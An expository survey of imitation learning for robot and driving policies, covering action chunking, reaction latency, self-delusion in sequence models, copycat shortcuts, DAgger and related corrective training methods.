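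Part of the benefit comes from how people demonstrate tasks. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators moved the gripper to the handle, paused for several steps and then pulled. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so the current image doesn't show whether to wait or pull, and a single-step policy mixes the two. An observation from before the pause helps indicate when to pull. Across Libero-90, the network predicted the demonstrator's action most accurately from an observation ten steps old, or half a second at 20 steps a second. But pauses explain only part of the benefit. How much a task's demonstrations depended on the past did not reliably predict how much chunking helped, and some tasks improved greatly even though a single-step policy predicted the recorded actions almost as well.

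Compounding error accounts for more of it. Lazzati and colleagues consider a deterministic system in which the gap between two next states is at most the gap between the current states plus the gap between the actions taken. They also assume that the policy's action changes by no more than the state does. Let δ be the robot's distance from where the demonstrator would be, and let ε be the policy's error on the demonstrator's states.

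A single-step policy may respond to a deviation δ with an action that is wrong by as much as δ plus ε, which can double the deviation at every step. Over H steps, the loss can therefore reach the order of 2^H × ε, as it does on a task constructed in the paper. A policy that takes k actions from one observation bases all of them on the same δ. Each action adds at most δ, so k steps multiply the deviation by at most k + 1. The task contains H/k such stretches, so the bound becomes (k + 1)^(H/k) × ε.

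For a task of 20 steps, the factor is about a million for single-step control, 1,296 for k = 5 and 121 for k = 10. A policy with a fixed delay of k steps has the same bound, because during any k steps it responds only to deviations from before they began. In both cases the action depends on an earlier state, which had less time to accumulate error. The result holds only if the network predicts all k actions accurately. It is weaker than the theorem of Zhang and colleagues because the bound still grows with task length, but it does not require the machine to damp deviations by itself.

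The benefit of chunking varies with the data and the model. On Libero-90, chunked control beat single-step control by 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task and by 20 points with 50. With π0.5, a large pretrained model, single-step control reached 91 to 97 per cent on three other Libero suites, compared with 97 to 99 per cent for chunks of ten. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that the pauses were removed from the model's training data.

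### Why one fixed delay falls short on harder tasks

Lazzati and colleagues explain the Tool Hang result by the repeated use of each recorded action. A chunking network learns to predict the same action from the current observation, from the one before it, and so on. They regard the network as an *ensemble*, a group of predictors that make different mistakes. Executing a chunk uses a different predictor at each step, whereas a fixed delay uses the same predictor throughout and repeats its mistakes.

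If so, a policy that picks its delay at random at every step should do about as well as chunking. It scored within half a point of chunking on Can and Transport and within about three and a half points on Square and Tool Hang, where the shortfalls were small but larger than the statistical error. A further control followed the usual order of delays but drew every action from a separate prediction, so that no two actions belonged to the same planned sequence. It scored 75.2 per cent on Tool Hang, the same as ordinary chunking, so committing to a coherent sequence made no difference there.

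Averaging the ensemble's predictions, the more common way to use an ensemble, worked less well. On the Robomimic tasks as a group, averaging gave a lower held-out error than chunking, yet success on Tool Hang fell from 75.2 to 42.2 per cent. Choosing by validation error would again have favoured the worse controller. Training five separate networks helped much more, especially on Transport, though it multiplies the computation needed for training.

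The main comparisons carried over to a real Franka arm, a common research robot, on three tasks: putting a carrot in a bowl, taking bread from a toaster and placing sushi in a cup. The delayed policy did better than single-step control but generally worse than chunking, while random delays did as well as chunking or better. Each result comes from 50 trials with the same starting positions, enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

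All of these experiments ran at 15 to 20 steps a second. At 50 to 60 steps a second, delayed policies no longer matched chunking unless the robot executed actions in runs of five. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that people correct visually guided movements only 2 to 10 times a second, so at a high recording rate neighbouring actions belong to a single human decision.

### The cost in reaction time

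Chunks and delays both help by keeping a policy from responding to its latest deviation, but they also keep it from responding to changes in the scene, such as a hand that has just entered the workspace. Success rates on Libero or Robomimic are unlikely to reveal this drawback, because most simulated imitation benchmarks are what Black and colleagues call "quasi-static", meaning that little moves unless the robot moves it. They instead built 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with random disturbances to the actions. On these tasks, their method performed better the fewer actions it executed before using a new prediction.

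At 50 steps a second, a chunk of 20 actions lasts 0.4 seconds. If someone reaches in just after an observation, the robot continues for 0.4 seconds before the policy receives an image with the hand in it. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 40 cm in that time. The average wait is 0.2 seconds.

Computing the next chunk takes further time. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, define reaction time as the interval from a sudden event to the robot's response. If the robot keeps moving while the model computes, and events come at random moments, the reaction time is spread evenly between

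computing time and computing time + execution time of the chunk

π0.5 had a measured computing time of 80 milliseconds on a fast graphics card (an RTX 4090). With the 20-action chunk, the longest reaction time would then be 0.48 seconds, or 48 cm of travel, before the arm begins to brake. A policy with a fixed delay can have a shorter worst-case reaction time. Ignoring computing time, chunks of ten actions at 20 steps a second can delay a response by 0.5 seconds, while a constant delay of five steps limits it to 0.3 seconds.

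FASTER shortens the computing time. Like diffusion policies, models such as π0.5 work in stages and normally finish all the actions of a chunk together. Lu and colleagues retrain the model to finish the first action after one stage and send it to the robot while the rest are still in progress. The table gives reaction times at 30 steps a second, calculated from measured computing times. They assume the shortest chunks that keep the robot moving without pausing. X-VLA is another model of the same type, and the RTX 4060 is a cheaper card. Something moving at 1 metre per second travels 1 millimetre each millisecond.

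| Model and card | Average, usual method | Average, FASTER | Longest, FASTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RTX 4090 | 130 ms | 112 ms | 162 ms |
| π0.5, RTX 4060 | 470 ms | 372 ms | 505 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4090 | 180 ms | 78 ms | 111 ms |
| X-VLA, RTX 4060 | 600 ms | 229 ms | 329 ms |

Even with the improvement, π0.5 on the cheaper card can travel half a metre before it responds.

Real-time chunking, a method from Black and colleagues, addresses a different problem, which is that a new chunk may conflict with the one the robot is already carrying out. For example, the old chunk may take the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it, and averaging them can send the arm straight at the obstacle. Real-time chunking instead fixes the actions that the robot will carry out while the new chunk is being computed, and generates the rest of that chunk to continue smoothly from them. With this method,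 adding 200 milliseconds of latency to a two-armed robot running at 50 steps a second did not reduce the rate at which it completed tasks such as folding shirts and lighting a candle. Averaging overlapping chunks under added latency made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

The smooth motion did not make the robot respond faster. With the extra latency, about 16 steps passed between an observation and the first action based on it, enough time to travel 32 cm at 1 metre per second. The task scores stayed the same, so they are evidently a poor measure of how soon the robot would react to a person.

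Other methods update only part of the policy's input. *VLASH* (2025) calculates where the robot will be when the new actions start and gives the policy that position, but with the old camera image. In *πR²*, Park and Tulsiani (2026) supply new joint readings every 40 milliseconds while the slower analysis of images and language runs in the background. They report success rates up to 30 per cent higher than the strongest alternative on real tasks. Joint readings can reveal a slipping object or an unexpected contact, but not a person the robot has yet to touch, so avoiding that contact still depends on the slower processing of camera images.

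A separate program can also check a chunk before the robot executes it. The filter in *CarryOn* (2026) uses a current depth image to predict how the gripper and any object it carries will move, then releases only the actions before the first unsafe one. If the first action is unsafe, the robot makes a short retreat. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) corrects the whole chunk with a control barrier function. In a real-world test, the arm went around a bottle that it knocked over when the filter was off. A check at the start of a chunk covers only obstacles visible or predictable at that moment, so a long chunk can become unsafe after approval if someone reaches into the workspace.

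The papers on faster reactions mainly measure task success, completion speed and computing time, not injuries or collision force. *PAC-ACT* (2026) measures force in 50 trials of a task where the robot must stay in contact with a surface. The median peak force under a cloned ACT policy was 105.4 newtons, above the 60-newton limit for touching metal. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for excessive force, reduced the median to 20.74 newtons. The 60-newton limit is specific to that task and does not establish what force would be safe against a person's hand.

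## When a controller treats its own past actions as evidence

Chunks and delays change how often a policy responds to what the robot observes. Another common change is to give the policy a memory of observations and actions from the last few seconds or the whole run. Memory should help, since one camera image rarely shows everything that matters. But part of that memory results from the policy's own actions, and a policy trained on someone else's recordings can make wrong inferences from it, even if it has learned the recordings perfectly.

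Suppose a person steers a robot arm by remote control and can see an object that a box hides from the robot's camera. In the recordings, the arm always reaches towards the object, so a model trained on them correctly learns that a reach to the left means the object is on the left. When the model controls the arm, it has to guess which way to reach. If it reaches left, it may treat its own movement as evidence that the object is there, close the gripper on nothing, and carry on as if the grasp had worked.

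In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) use the term *self-delusion* for a controller's treating its own past actions as evidence. Their argument concerns *sequence models*, which predict each item in a sequence from the items before it. Language models and many robot policies work this way.

### The prize and the frog

Their smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. Let θ be the number of the prize box, which is 1 or 2 with probability ½ each. An expert who knows θ always opens the prize box, so the recordings, which do not include θ itself, show the expert finding a prize in box 1 or box 2 equally often.

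A model trained on these recordings gives each box a probability of ½, which is correct. If it watches the expert open box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, which is also correct. Now the model chooses for itself, and its random choice falls on box 1. The same calculation gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1, and therefore P(prize | a = 1) = 1

It would have predicted the prize with equal certainty after choosing box 2. The correct probability is ½ in both cases, because a random choice gives no information about where the prize is.

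The mistake is to *condition* on the action when the model should *intervene*. Conditioning means learning that something happened and asking what that suggests about its causes. Seeing people with umbrellas is a reason to expect rain. Intervening means making the thing happen, which cuts it off from its usual causes, so handing out umbrellas is no reason to expect rain. The notation for an intervention is do(a). After action a and observation o, the two calculations are

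conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The two lines differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have taken this action if θ were true. This factor belongs in the calculation when the expert chose the action, but must be left out when the model did. The model may still learn from the result of its action, which enters as the last factor in both lines. In the box game, before the box is opened, the second line leaves each value of θ with probability ½, so the predicted chance of a prize is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

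### How a failure can strengthen a wrong belief

In the box game the delusion spoils only a prediction, but when the model has to keep choosing, the delusion also spoils its later choices. Ortega and colleagues show this with a *five-armed bandit*, a game with five levers, called arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. A somewhat careless expert who knows which arm is best pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1.

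An expert is therefore six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best one as when another arm is. A pull of the best arm is a third as likely to fail as a pull of any other arm (0.25 against 0.75), and three times as likely to pay out. Multiplying the factor for the expert's choice by the factor for the result gives the change in the odds that the pulled arm is the best, compared with any other arm.

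| Result of the model's own pull | Conditioning on the pull | Intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | odds × 18 | odds × 3 |
| No payout | odds × 2 | odds ÷ 3 |

A model that treats its own pulls as evidence assigns a higher probability to an arm being the best each time that arm fails. After five failures in a row on the first arm it tried, that probability is 89 per cent, when it should be about 0.1 per cent.

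Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. With conditioning, one run pulled a wrong arm in 19 of the 20 rounds, another settled mostly on a different wrong arm, and the third happened to settle on the best one. With intervention, all three runs tried several arms first, then chose the best arm in 14 of their last 15 pulls.

Six runs are only an illustration. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested the same kind of game in many settings, with 100 trials of 2,000 rounds in each. Intervention matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Conditioning worked in some settings and failed in others, with a sharp boundary between them. Where it failed, the model repeated its first random choice forever and was right one time in five.

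With the expert above, each pull of a wrong arm falsely multiplies the odds in that arm's favor by 6. Feedback outweighs this on average only if it is misleading less than about one time in ten. The boundary is sharp because repeated pulls build up confidence in the wrong arm just above that rate and reduce it just below. When the expert is more careless, the false factor is smaller, which fits the finding that conditioning then succeeded over a wider range of settings.

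Swamy and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated running robots. The expert knew a target speed that changed from run to run, while on one task the learner saw only whether it was going too fast or too slow. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average, but the same history did not hurt a policy trained with DAgger's expert corrections.

### Two kinds of teaching

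A designer who knows the rules of the game can simply leave out the factor P(a | θ). A neural network trained on sequences has no such factor to remove, because it has learned the whole calculation as one function. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training. In each training run, a program draws θ at random and shows it to the expert but not to the model. Every round then goes as follows:

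1. The model gives a probability to each action the expert might take, and picks its own action at random according to those probabilities.
2. The model's action takes effect and enters its history.
3. The expert, who knows θ, names the action that they would have taken at this point. The training loss is −log P(expert's action), so the model learns to give that action a higher probability. The expert's action never enters the history.
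4. The model predicts the next observation, the world produces the real one, and the loss is −log P(observation).

The third step uses an action that nobody took as its target (*counterfactual teaching*), and the fourth uses what actually followed (*factual teaching*).

In the box game, suppose the model opens box 1 and gets a second try. If it has not yet seen inside, the expert names box 1 in half of the training runs and box 2 in the other half. The model learns that its own choice says nothing about θ. If a frog has appeared, the expert always names box 2, and the model learns to switch. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained to the optimum this way predicts

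P(next expert action | do(own past actions), past observations)

which is the calculation that succeeded in the bandit game.

### Why more recordings do not help

Ordinary recordings are enough for factual teaching, but not for counterfactual teaching once the model picks an action that differs from the recorded one. The recording shows only what followed the expert's action, so it lacks the observation that would have followed the model's, and nobody is present to say what the expert would have done next.

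In the box game, every recording that begins with box 1 comes from a run with the prize in box 1. If the model opens box 1 and we switch to another recording that begins with that action, we therefore put the prize where the model guessed. None of these recordings contains a frog, so training on more of them only brings the model's estimated chance of a prize after opening box 1 closer to 1.

The difficulty remains even when no events are missing from the data. Because the bandit's expert makes mistakes, a large enough dataset contains every possible sequence of pulls and payouts. But how often each sequence occurs depends on the expert's knowledge of θ, and the recordings do not include θ. More data therefore improves the estimate of what an expert's action reveals, but not of the effect of the model's own action. Inferring that effect requires an assumption about what the expert knew, and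 Ortega and colleagues left open how to build such assumptions into training. They add that policies conditioned on a desired return have the same weakness, because choosing the return is itself an action.

Self-delusion differs from the compounding errors of cloned controllers, which start from a small error in copying the expert. A self-deluded model may have copied the expert without error.

### Learning from whether the lock opened

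Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who knows the hidden factor and can answer questions during training. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested a less demanding correction. In their simulated game, a player opened a padlock by setting 15 two-way switches to a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. The first ten positions of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 flips.

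A small transformer trained on these recordings could learn the correct positions of the first ten switches but had to guess the rest. In the recordings, every flip of one of the remaining switches put that switch in the right position. The model therefore predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses too. In a smaller version with three unknown switches, it predicted success with near certainty after trying only four of the eight combinations.

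Douglas and colleagues measured the delusion as the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the model's predicted chance that the lock would open and the true chance. The divergence is zero when the two agree. It is 1.386 when the model is certain of success but the true chance is one in four, if the calculation weights the outcomes by the model's own probabilities. They then let the model play, marked each game as a success or failure depending on whether it found the code, and trained it further on those games.

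| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings only | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Expert recordings, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Random play only | not given | 0.05% |

The delusion fell by almost seven-eighths, while success hardly changed. Both trained models did about as well as a player who flips each of the five unknown switches once, which passes through 6 of their 32 combinations and opens the lock 19 per cent of the time. The further training made the model much better at predicting its failures but hardly better at avoiding them, so almost all of its skill at opening the lock came from the recordings.

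In the second stage, the padlock model produced the situations itself, but the training targets came from the lock. No expert took part. The model chose its flips without access to the code and was shown only whether they had worked. This training succeeds only if the hidden factor is drawn afresh, independently of the model's actions, and the true result goes into the data. Without such a result, training a model on its own output reinforces its errors. Ortega and colleagues warn that a language model retrained on its own text would only confirm its delusions.

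### Driving policies that repeat their last action

Driving researchers encountered a related fault before anyone had described it in these terms. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a camera that shows both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A cloned policy can predict most of the recorded braking from the light alone. On the road, it then brakes only if the light is on, but the light comes on only if it brakes. They call this kind of mistake *causal confusion*, in which a policy relies on something that merely accompanies the expert's action.

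A history of the car's own movement can mislead a policy in much the same way. De Haan and colleagues cite a comparison by Wang and colleagues, run in a video game with realistic street scenes, between two cloned policies that differed only in whether they received the car's past path. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better.

| Policy | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
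|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.9 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 269.0 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy that predicted the recordings better had nearly twice as many collisions. Collision counts varied widely (the reported spread was ±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without), but that policy also did worse on distance and interventions.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, traced many such cases to one shortcut, copying the previous action. For example, in a 200-frame recording of a car that waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that always repeats the last action is right on all but one frame, or 99.5 per cent of the time. If the same policy controls the waiting car, the car never moves, because the policy keeps repeating the action of waiting. Wen and colleagues expected this *copycat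 problem* wherever the expert's successive actions are similar and the policy can infer the last one from its history.

To test this idea, a small network was trained to predict each action from the previous nine. On all six simulated robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. The error in predicting the clone's actions was about a third of the error for the expert's on HalfCheetah, and less than a thirtieth on Humanoid. More predictable clones tended to earn less reward, and some HalfCheetah clones never started to run.

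Copying does not always come from self-delusion. At the traffic light, the image shows the reason for the expert's action, so a policy that learned the recordings exactly would drive off on green. More data or a penalty on the shortcut can help in such cases. Wen and colleagues trained their policy to discard information about the previous action unless it helped to predict the next one, which improved performance on a range of tasks. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) proposes a network that blocks the shortcut by design. When the recording lacks the expert's reason, however, repeating the last action may be the best available prediction of the expert's next one. Swamy and colleagues argue that no method based on recordings alone can then offer a strong guarantee, and that the learner has to interact with its environment.

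### When the hidden factor is visible

If the model can observe θ, self-delusion disappears. Someone who already knows which box has the prize learns nothing about its location from seeing which box the expert opens, so conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical domains because the observations are rich enough to identify the task and the expert's intentions.

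Whether recent observations give a policy enough information can depend on small details of the task. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (Agarwal, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares two simulated tasks in which a robot moves a block to the centre of a table and then back to where it started. The robot pushes the block in one task and grasps it in the other. Policies that saw only the last four or eight frames could push a block to the centre and back to one of the possible starting places. The pusher has to be behind the block, so a single image shows which way the block is going. A grasped block looks the same in both directions, and in that task the policies switched between moving it to the centre and moving it back. The resulting jerky movements led to collisions and failed grasps.

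For a real robot, this suggests recording whatever the demonstrator relied on. If the demonstrator could see behind the box, adding a second camera that gives the policy the same view would remove the hidden factor without changing the training targets.

### Robot policies with memory in 2025 and 2026

The newest tests suggest that copying past actions is no longer the usual fault. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) repeated the predictability test on manipulation tasks. Older policies, which predict a single best action, still followed their own past actions more closely than the expert did, but diffusion policies made too little use of their past actions. Training diffusion policies to reconstruct past actions along with future ones brought them closer to the expert. On four real-world tasks that require memory, policies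 trained this way had an average success rate of 70 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for policies without history. Policies that received the history without the extra training target almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, also found that plain history gave little benefit on a real two-armed robot. Their own method limits the policy's history to a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, which a separate vision-language model picks out. The table shows success rates, rounded to the nearest per cent.

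| Task | Current images only | Plain history | History and past-action targets | Key moments only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for a key | 11 | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| Add two handfuls of marshmallows | 40 | 25 | 35 | 65 |
| Replace a mug | 0 | 5 | 40 | 60 |
| Sort and restack a puzzle | 7 | 21 | 52 | 56 |
| All four tasks, on average | 14 | 13 | 32 | 54 |

With plain history, the robot sometimes went through the motion of dropping marshmallows when its gripper was empty, as if replaying a demonstration. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute this to poor coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and expert recordings contain few of the histories that a robot produces when it makes mistakes. In a simulated password-entry task, they trained the policy to report how many buttons it had pressed, which was what it needed to remember. Its reports became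 more accurate on expert recordings, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86 to 18 per cent, and task success fell from 56 to 19 per cent. Predicting longer action chunks reduced the problem, and on the mug task plain history caught up once there were enough demonstrations.

Agarwal and colleagues dispute that plain history is so fragile. They trained nearly 200 diffusion policies and found that the result depended heavily on the network, the amount of data and the task. With a different network design and 100 demonstrations, a robot with a history of 92 frames did well on a version of the marshmallow task. The diffusion transformer, which both earlier studies used, did badly in their simulations, which may explain part of the disagreement. They did see the familiar warning sign with few demonstrations and a widely used network, where a longer history lowered the error on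 held-out recordings but also lowered success when the policy ran. Each of their results comes from a single training run.

In most of these tasks, the robot's own past images contain the missing information. The tests therefore show how well a policy uses its memory, and are less informative about what happens when the demonstrator knew something the robot never sees.

A version of the copying problem also affects systems that learn from human corrections. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) leave a large pretrained policy unchanged and train a small network to add a correction to its actions. The target for this correction is the operator's action minus the large policy's action. If the small network receives the large policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour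 from a few examples, so Guo and colleagues withhold that input. With two hours of human data, their full system raised success at inserting a plug into a socket from 10.0 to 53.3 per cent. They note that researchers still disagree about whether such failures are causal confusion or a form of covariate shift, and describe these failures as a group as "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

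## Training on situations the controller produced itself

Most of the failures described so far begin when a controller reaches situations that its recordings do not cover. A direct remedy is to let the controller run and train it on the situations it reaches. Nobody recorded what should happen in those situations, so the targets have to come from another source. An expert can name the right action, a program can construct one from the nearest recording, or the controller can learn to imitate those of its own attempts that pass a check on the outcome. In general, targets that take less effort to obtain are less trustworthy.

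### An expert labels the policy's own states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the expert-correction method from the first section. Its simplest form has these steps:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
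2. The current policy performs the task by itself.
3. For every state the policy reached, the expert names the action they would have taken there. This action serves only as a target, as in the counterfactual teaching of the previous section.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a fixed number of rounds, and the policy that does best in validation is the result.

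The benefit shows in how the cost of errors grows with the length of the task. Let ε be the probability that the policy's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states the policy reaches in T steps. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards and finishes the task. The proof compares imaginary runs numbered 0 to T. In run k, the policy controls the first k steps and the expert controls the rest, so the expert controls all of run 0 and the policy controls all of run T.

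1. Runs t − 1 and t are the same until step t, when the expert acts in one and the policy in the other. The expert finishes both.
2. The policy was in control until then, so the state at step t is one that the policy reaches by itself. The probability of a disagreement there is εₜ, and the average of these probabilities over all T steps is ε.
3. If the two actions agree, the runs cost the same. If they differ, run t costs at most u more.
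4. Run t therefore costs at most uεₜ more than run t − 1 on average. Adding up all T differences gives

cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 2, the extra cost is at most 0.2, compared with 10 under the quadratic bound for plain cloning. Doubling the task length doubles the 0.2 bound to 0.4.

The bound depends on u, which measures how well the expert can recover from a mistake. It is small if a driver can steer back to the centre of the lane within a few steps. If one wrong command drops a glass, u can be as large as T and the bound is again T²ε, because expert labels cannot reduce the damage from an irreversible mistake.

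The bound also requires a policy with a small error on the states it reaches itself, and every round of training changes both the policy and those states. Ross and colleagues address this with *online learning*, the theory of repeated choices whose losses become known only afterwards. Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best over all earlier rounds combined. For suitable losses, the average loss of the policies chosen this way approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight, and at least one of them must do as well as the average. The number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to uT.

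The losses are strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, but the training loss of a deep network generally is not. A single policy must also be able to imitate the expert on all the states collected, including those from the clumsy early rounds. Because the bound counts disagreements, it has little bearing on continuous commands.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game, where a linear controller steered a kart around a track floating in space that it could fall off at any point. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the human's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after 15. Each round added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images, recorded at five images a second, so 15 rounds took roughly 50 minutes of driving.

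### Who is in control when things go wrong

DAgger puts the policy in control when it is at its worst. A kart that falls off the track in a game is returned to the centre, but a real van that leaves the road could be damaged. Some of the data from those early rounds is also of little use. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the untrained character spent much of its time stuck against the same obstacles. Ross and colleagues therefore let the expert take a share of the actions, halving that share each round. The average distance covered rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 out of about 4,300. Random sharing of this kind gives more varied data but does not prevent accidents, since the expert may not be in control at the critical moment.

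Human takeover is safer. A person watches the robot and takes control when it is about to fail, and the takeover becomes training data. Developers of commercial robot models also use such data. Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024), in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, point out that these methods still need someone to supervise the robot until an intervention is necessary, as well as measures to prevent unsafe behaviour. Unlike DAgger's data, the recording starts in a situation that the policy produced but continues through situations that the human produces. It shows a way to recover, but not what the policy would have done next, and it covers only the problems that the human noticed in time.

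Other methods use a program to decide when to involve the expert. *DADAgger* (2023) requests expert labels only where several versions of the network disagree. This saves the expert's time but depends on the policy's own uncertainty, so it misses mistakes that all the versions share. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), applied to a driving policy in the CARLA simulator, predicts how the scene will develop and triggers the expert while the situation is still solvable, in effect before u becomes large. The prediction assumes that other road users do not react over the next few moments, so it can be wrong when one of them changes course.

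### Disturbing the expert instead

The expert can also stay in control throughout while a program adds random noise to their commands. The robot then strays from the path, the expert corrects it, and the recording contains the recoveries that clean demonstrations lack. Zhang and colleagues, whose theorem on action chunking applies only to machines that are stable by themselves, propose this method for the others. Three details matter:

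1. The robot carries out the expert's command plus the noise, but the recording keeps the command without the noise.
2. Some of the demonstrations, half of them in the theorem, have no noise at all.
3. The program collects all the data once, before training, and never runs the learned policy.

The one-line model from the section on small errors shows why this helps. In that example, the recordings stayed within 0.1 mm of the path, so a clone that had learned no correction differed from the expert by at most 0.07 mm. If each command comes with a random push of up to 10 mm in either direction, the expert's deviations grow to a typical size of 6.7 mm. The same clone is then typically wrong by almost 5 mm, which is large enough for training to detect and correct.

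Noise does not need to explore every direction. A policy's mistakes reach the machine through its commands, and so does the noise. The deviations that the closed loop magnifies most are therefore also the ones that the noise makes largest in the recordings. For a smooth machine and a smooth expert who keeps it stable, Zhang and colleagues prove that

run-time error ≤ constant × (T/σ²) × training error

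where σ is the size of the noise and both errors are sums of squares. The growth with T is linear instead of exponential, even if the machine is unstable without control. If only noisy runs are available, a further error that depends on σ can remain however small the training error becomes, because the noise shifts the whole run away from the path that an undisturbed expert would take. Adding clean runs removes it, which allows larger noise.

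On HalfCheetah, one of the simulated running robots, noise worked about as well as DAgger and DART, an older method that shapes the noise to resemble the policy's own errors. On Humanoid, noise could do better than either, partly because DAgger's early policies gave it poor runs to learn from. Recording the noisy commands instead of the clean ones was "catastrophic" at the highest noise level, where a typical disturbance was about a fifth of the full range of each command.

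Larger disturbances gave better policies, up to a point, but they may be unacceptable on a real arm beside a person. Zhang and colleagues doubt that uniform noise suits highly dexterous work. Their theory also assumes smoothness, but forces change abruptly when a gripper touches an object.

### Recorded traffic as the source of corrections

Driving researchers have large logs of human traffic but cannot ask the drivers what they would have done from other positions. In *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024) use the logs to construct training targets for those positions. Their policy chooses among 2,048 short movements, called *tokens*, each lasting half a second. The target is the token that ends closest to the next recorded position. If the policy has drifted 30 cm to the right of the recorded path, for example, the target is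 a token that steers left. This target is computed geometrically from the recorded path, since the human driver did not steer left at that moment.

This works only near the recording. If the policy goes straight on at a junction where the driver turned left, the nearest token may take the car across the kerb. The method, CAT-K (Closest Among Top-K), therefore lets the policy drive but keeps it close to the log:

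1. The policy starts from a recorded state and gives a probability to each token.
2. From the K most probable tokens, the program carries out the one that ends nearest the recorded next position.
3. The target is the token that ends nearest that position out of the whole vocabulary, whether or not the policy considered it probable.
4. The state actually reached becomes the next input, and the steps repeat.

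The policy drives freely when K = 1. When K equals the vocabulary size, the car follows the log as closely as the tokens allow, and the method reduces to behaviour cloning. In the table, a policy controls one car for eight seconds in each of 880 recorded scenes. This policy chooses among a small number of continuous movements rather than tokens.

| Training | Collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|
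| Behaviour cloning | 5.68% | 0.53% |
| More behaviour cloning | 5.99% | 0.58% |
| Free rollouts, corrected towards the log | 4.33% | 1.38% |
| CAT-K rollouts, K = 3 | 4.22% | 0.35% |

Training the policy on situations it had produced itself reduced its collisions by about a quarter, while more cloning did not help. Free rollouts prevented nearly as many collisions but more than doubled the off-road rate, presumably because many of their corrections were invalid. If the rates are shares of the 880 scenes, the first method reduced collisions from 50 scenes to 37, but it reduced off-road driving by only one or two scenes, too few to support a firm conclusion about off-road driving.

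In a related test on simulated traffic, Zhang, Karkus and colleagues found that adding noise to the recorded paths did not help. They suggest that noise added without regard to the policy produces states the policy would never reach. The result seems to contradict the success of noise on the running robots. The source of the correction may also matter, because the running robots' expert could respond to each disturbance, while the program in the traffic test could only aim back at the recorded path.

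*RoaD* (Rollouts as Demonstrations; Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to policies with continuous outputs. Expert guidance steers the policy's rollouts towards good driving, and the policy then trains on those rollouts as demonstrations. The training target is therefore partly the policy's own behaviour, improved by the guidance. The method needs orders of magnitude less data than reinforcement learning.

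The reliability of such targets is disputed. *OPTED* (2026) compares recovery targets from a variant of RoaD, which uses hand-written rules, with targets from a teacher policy that needs no rendered camera images. It reports that the rule-based targets often showed poor or unsafe driving. With the same training budget, the teacher's targets did better on two driving networks, raising one network's score from 26.5 to 41.8 per cent and the other's from 3.9 to 37.1 per cent. In another test, the distance between infractions rose from 140 to 210 metres, though the car was still far from safe enough for the road.

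*Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) questions whether the guidance is necessary. It studies the related task of predicting where road users will go, letting the model drift freely and training it against the original log. It mixes these examples with ordinary ones throughout training, which may limit the damage from invalid corrections.

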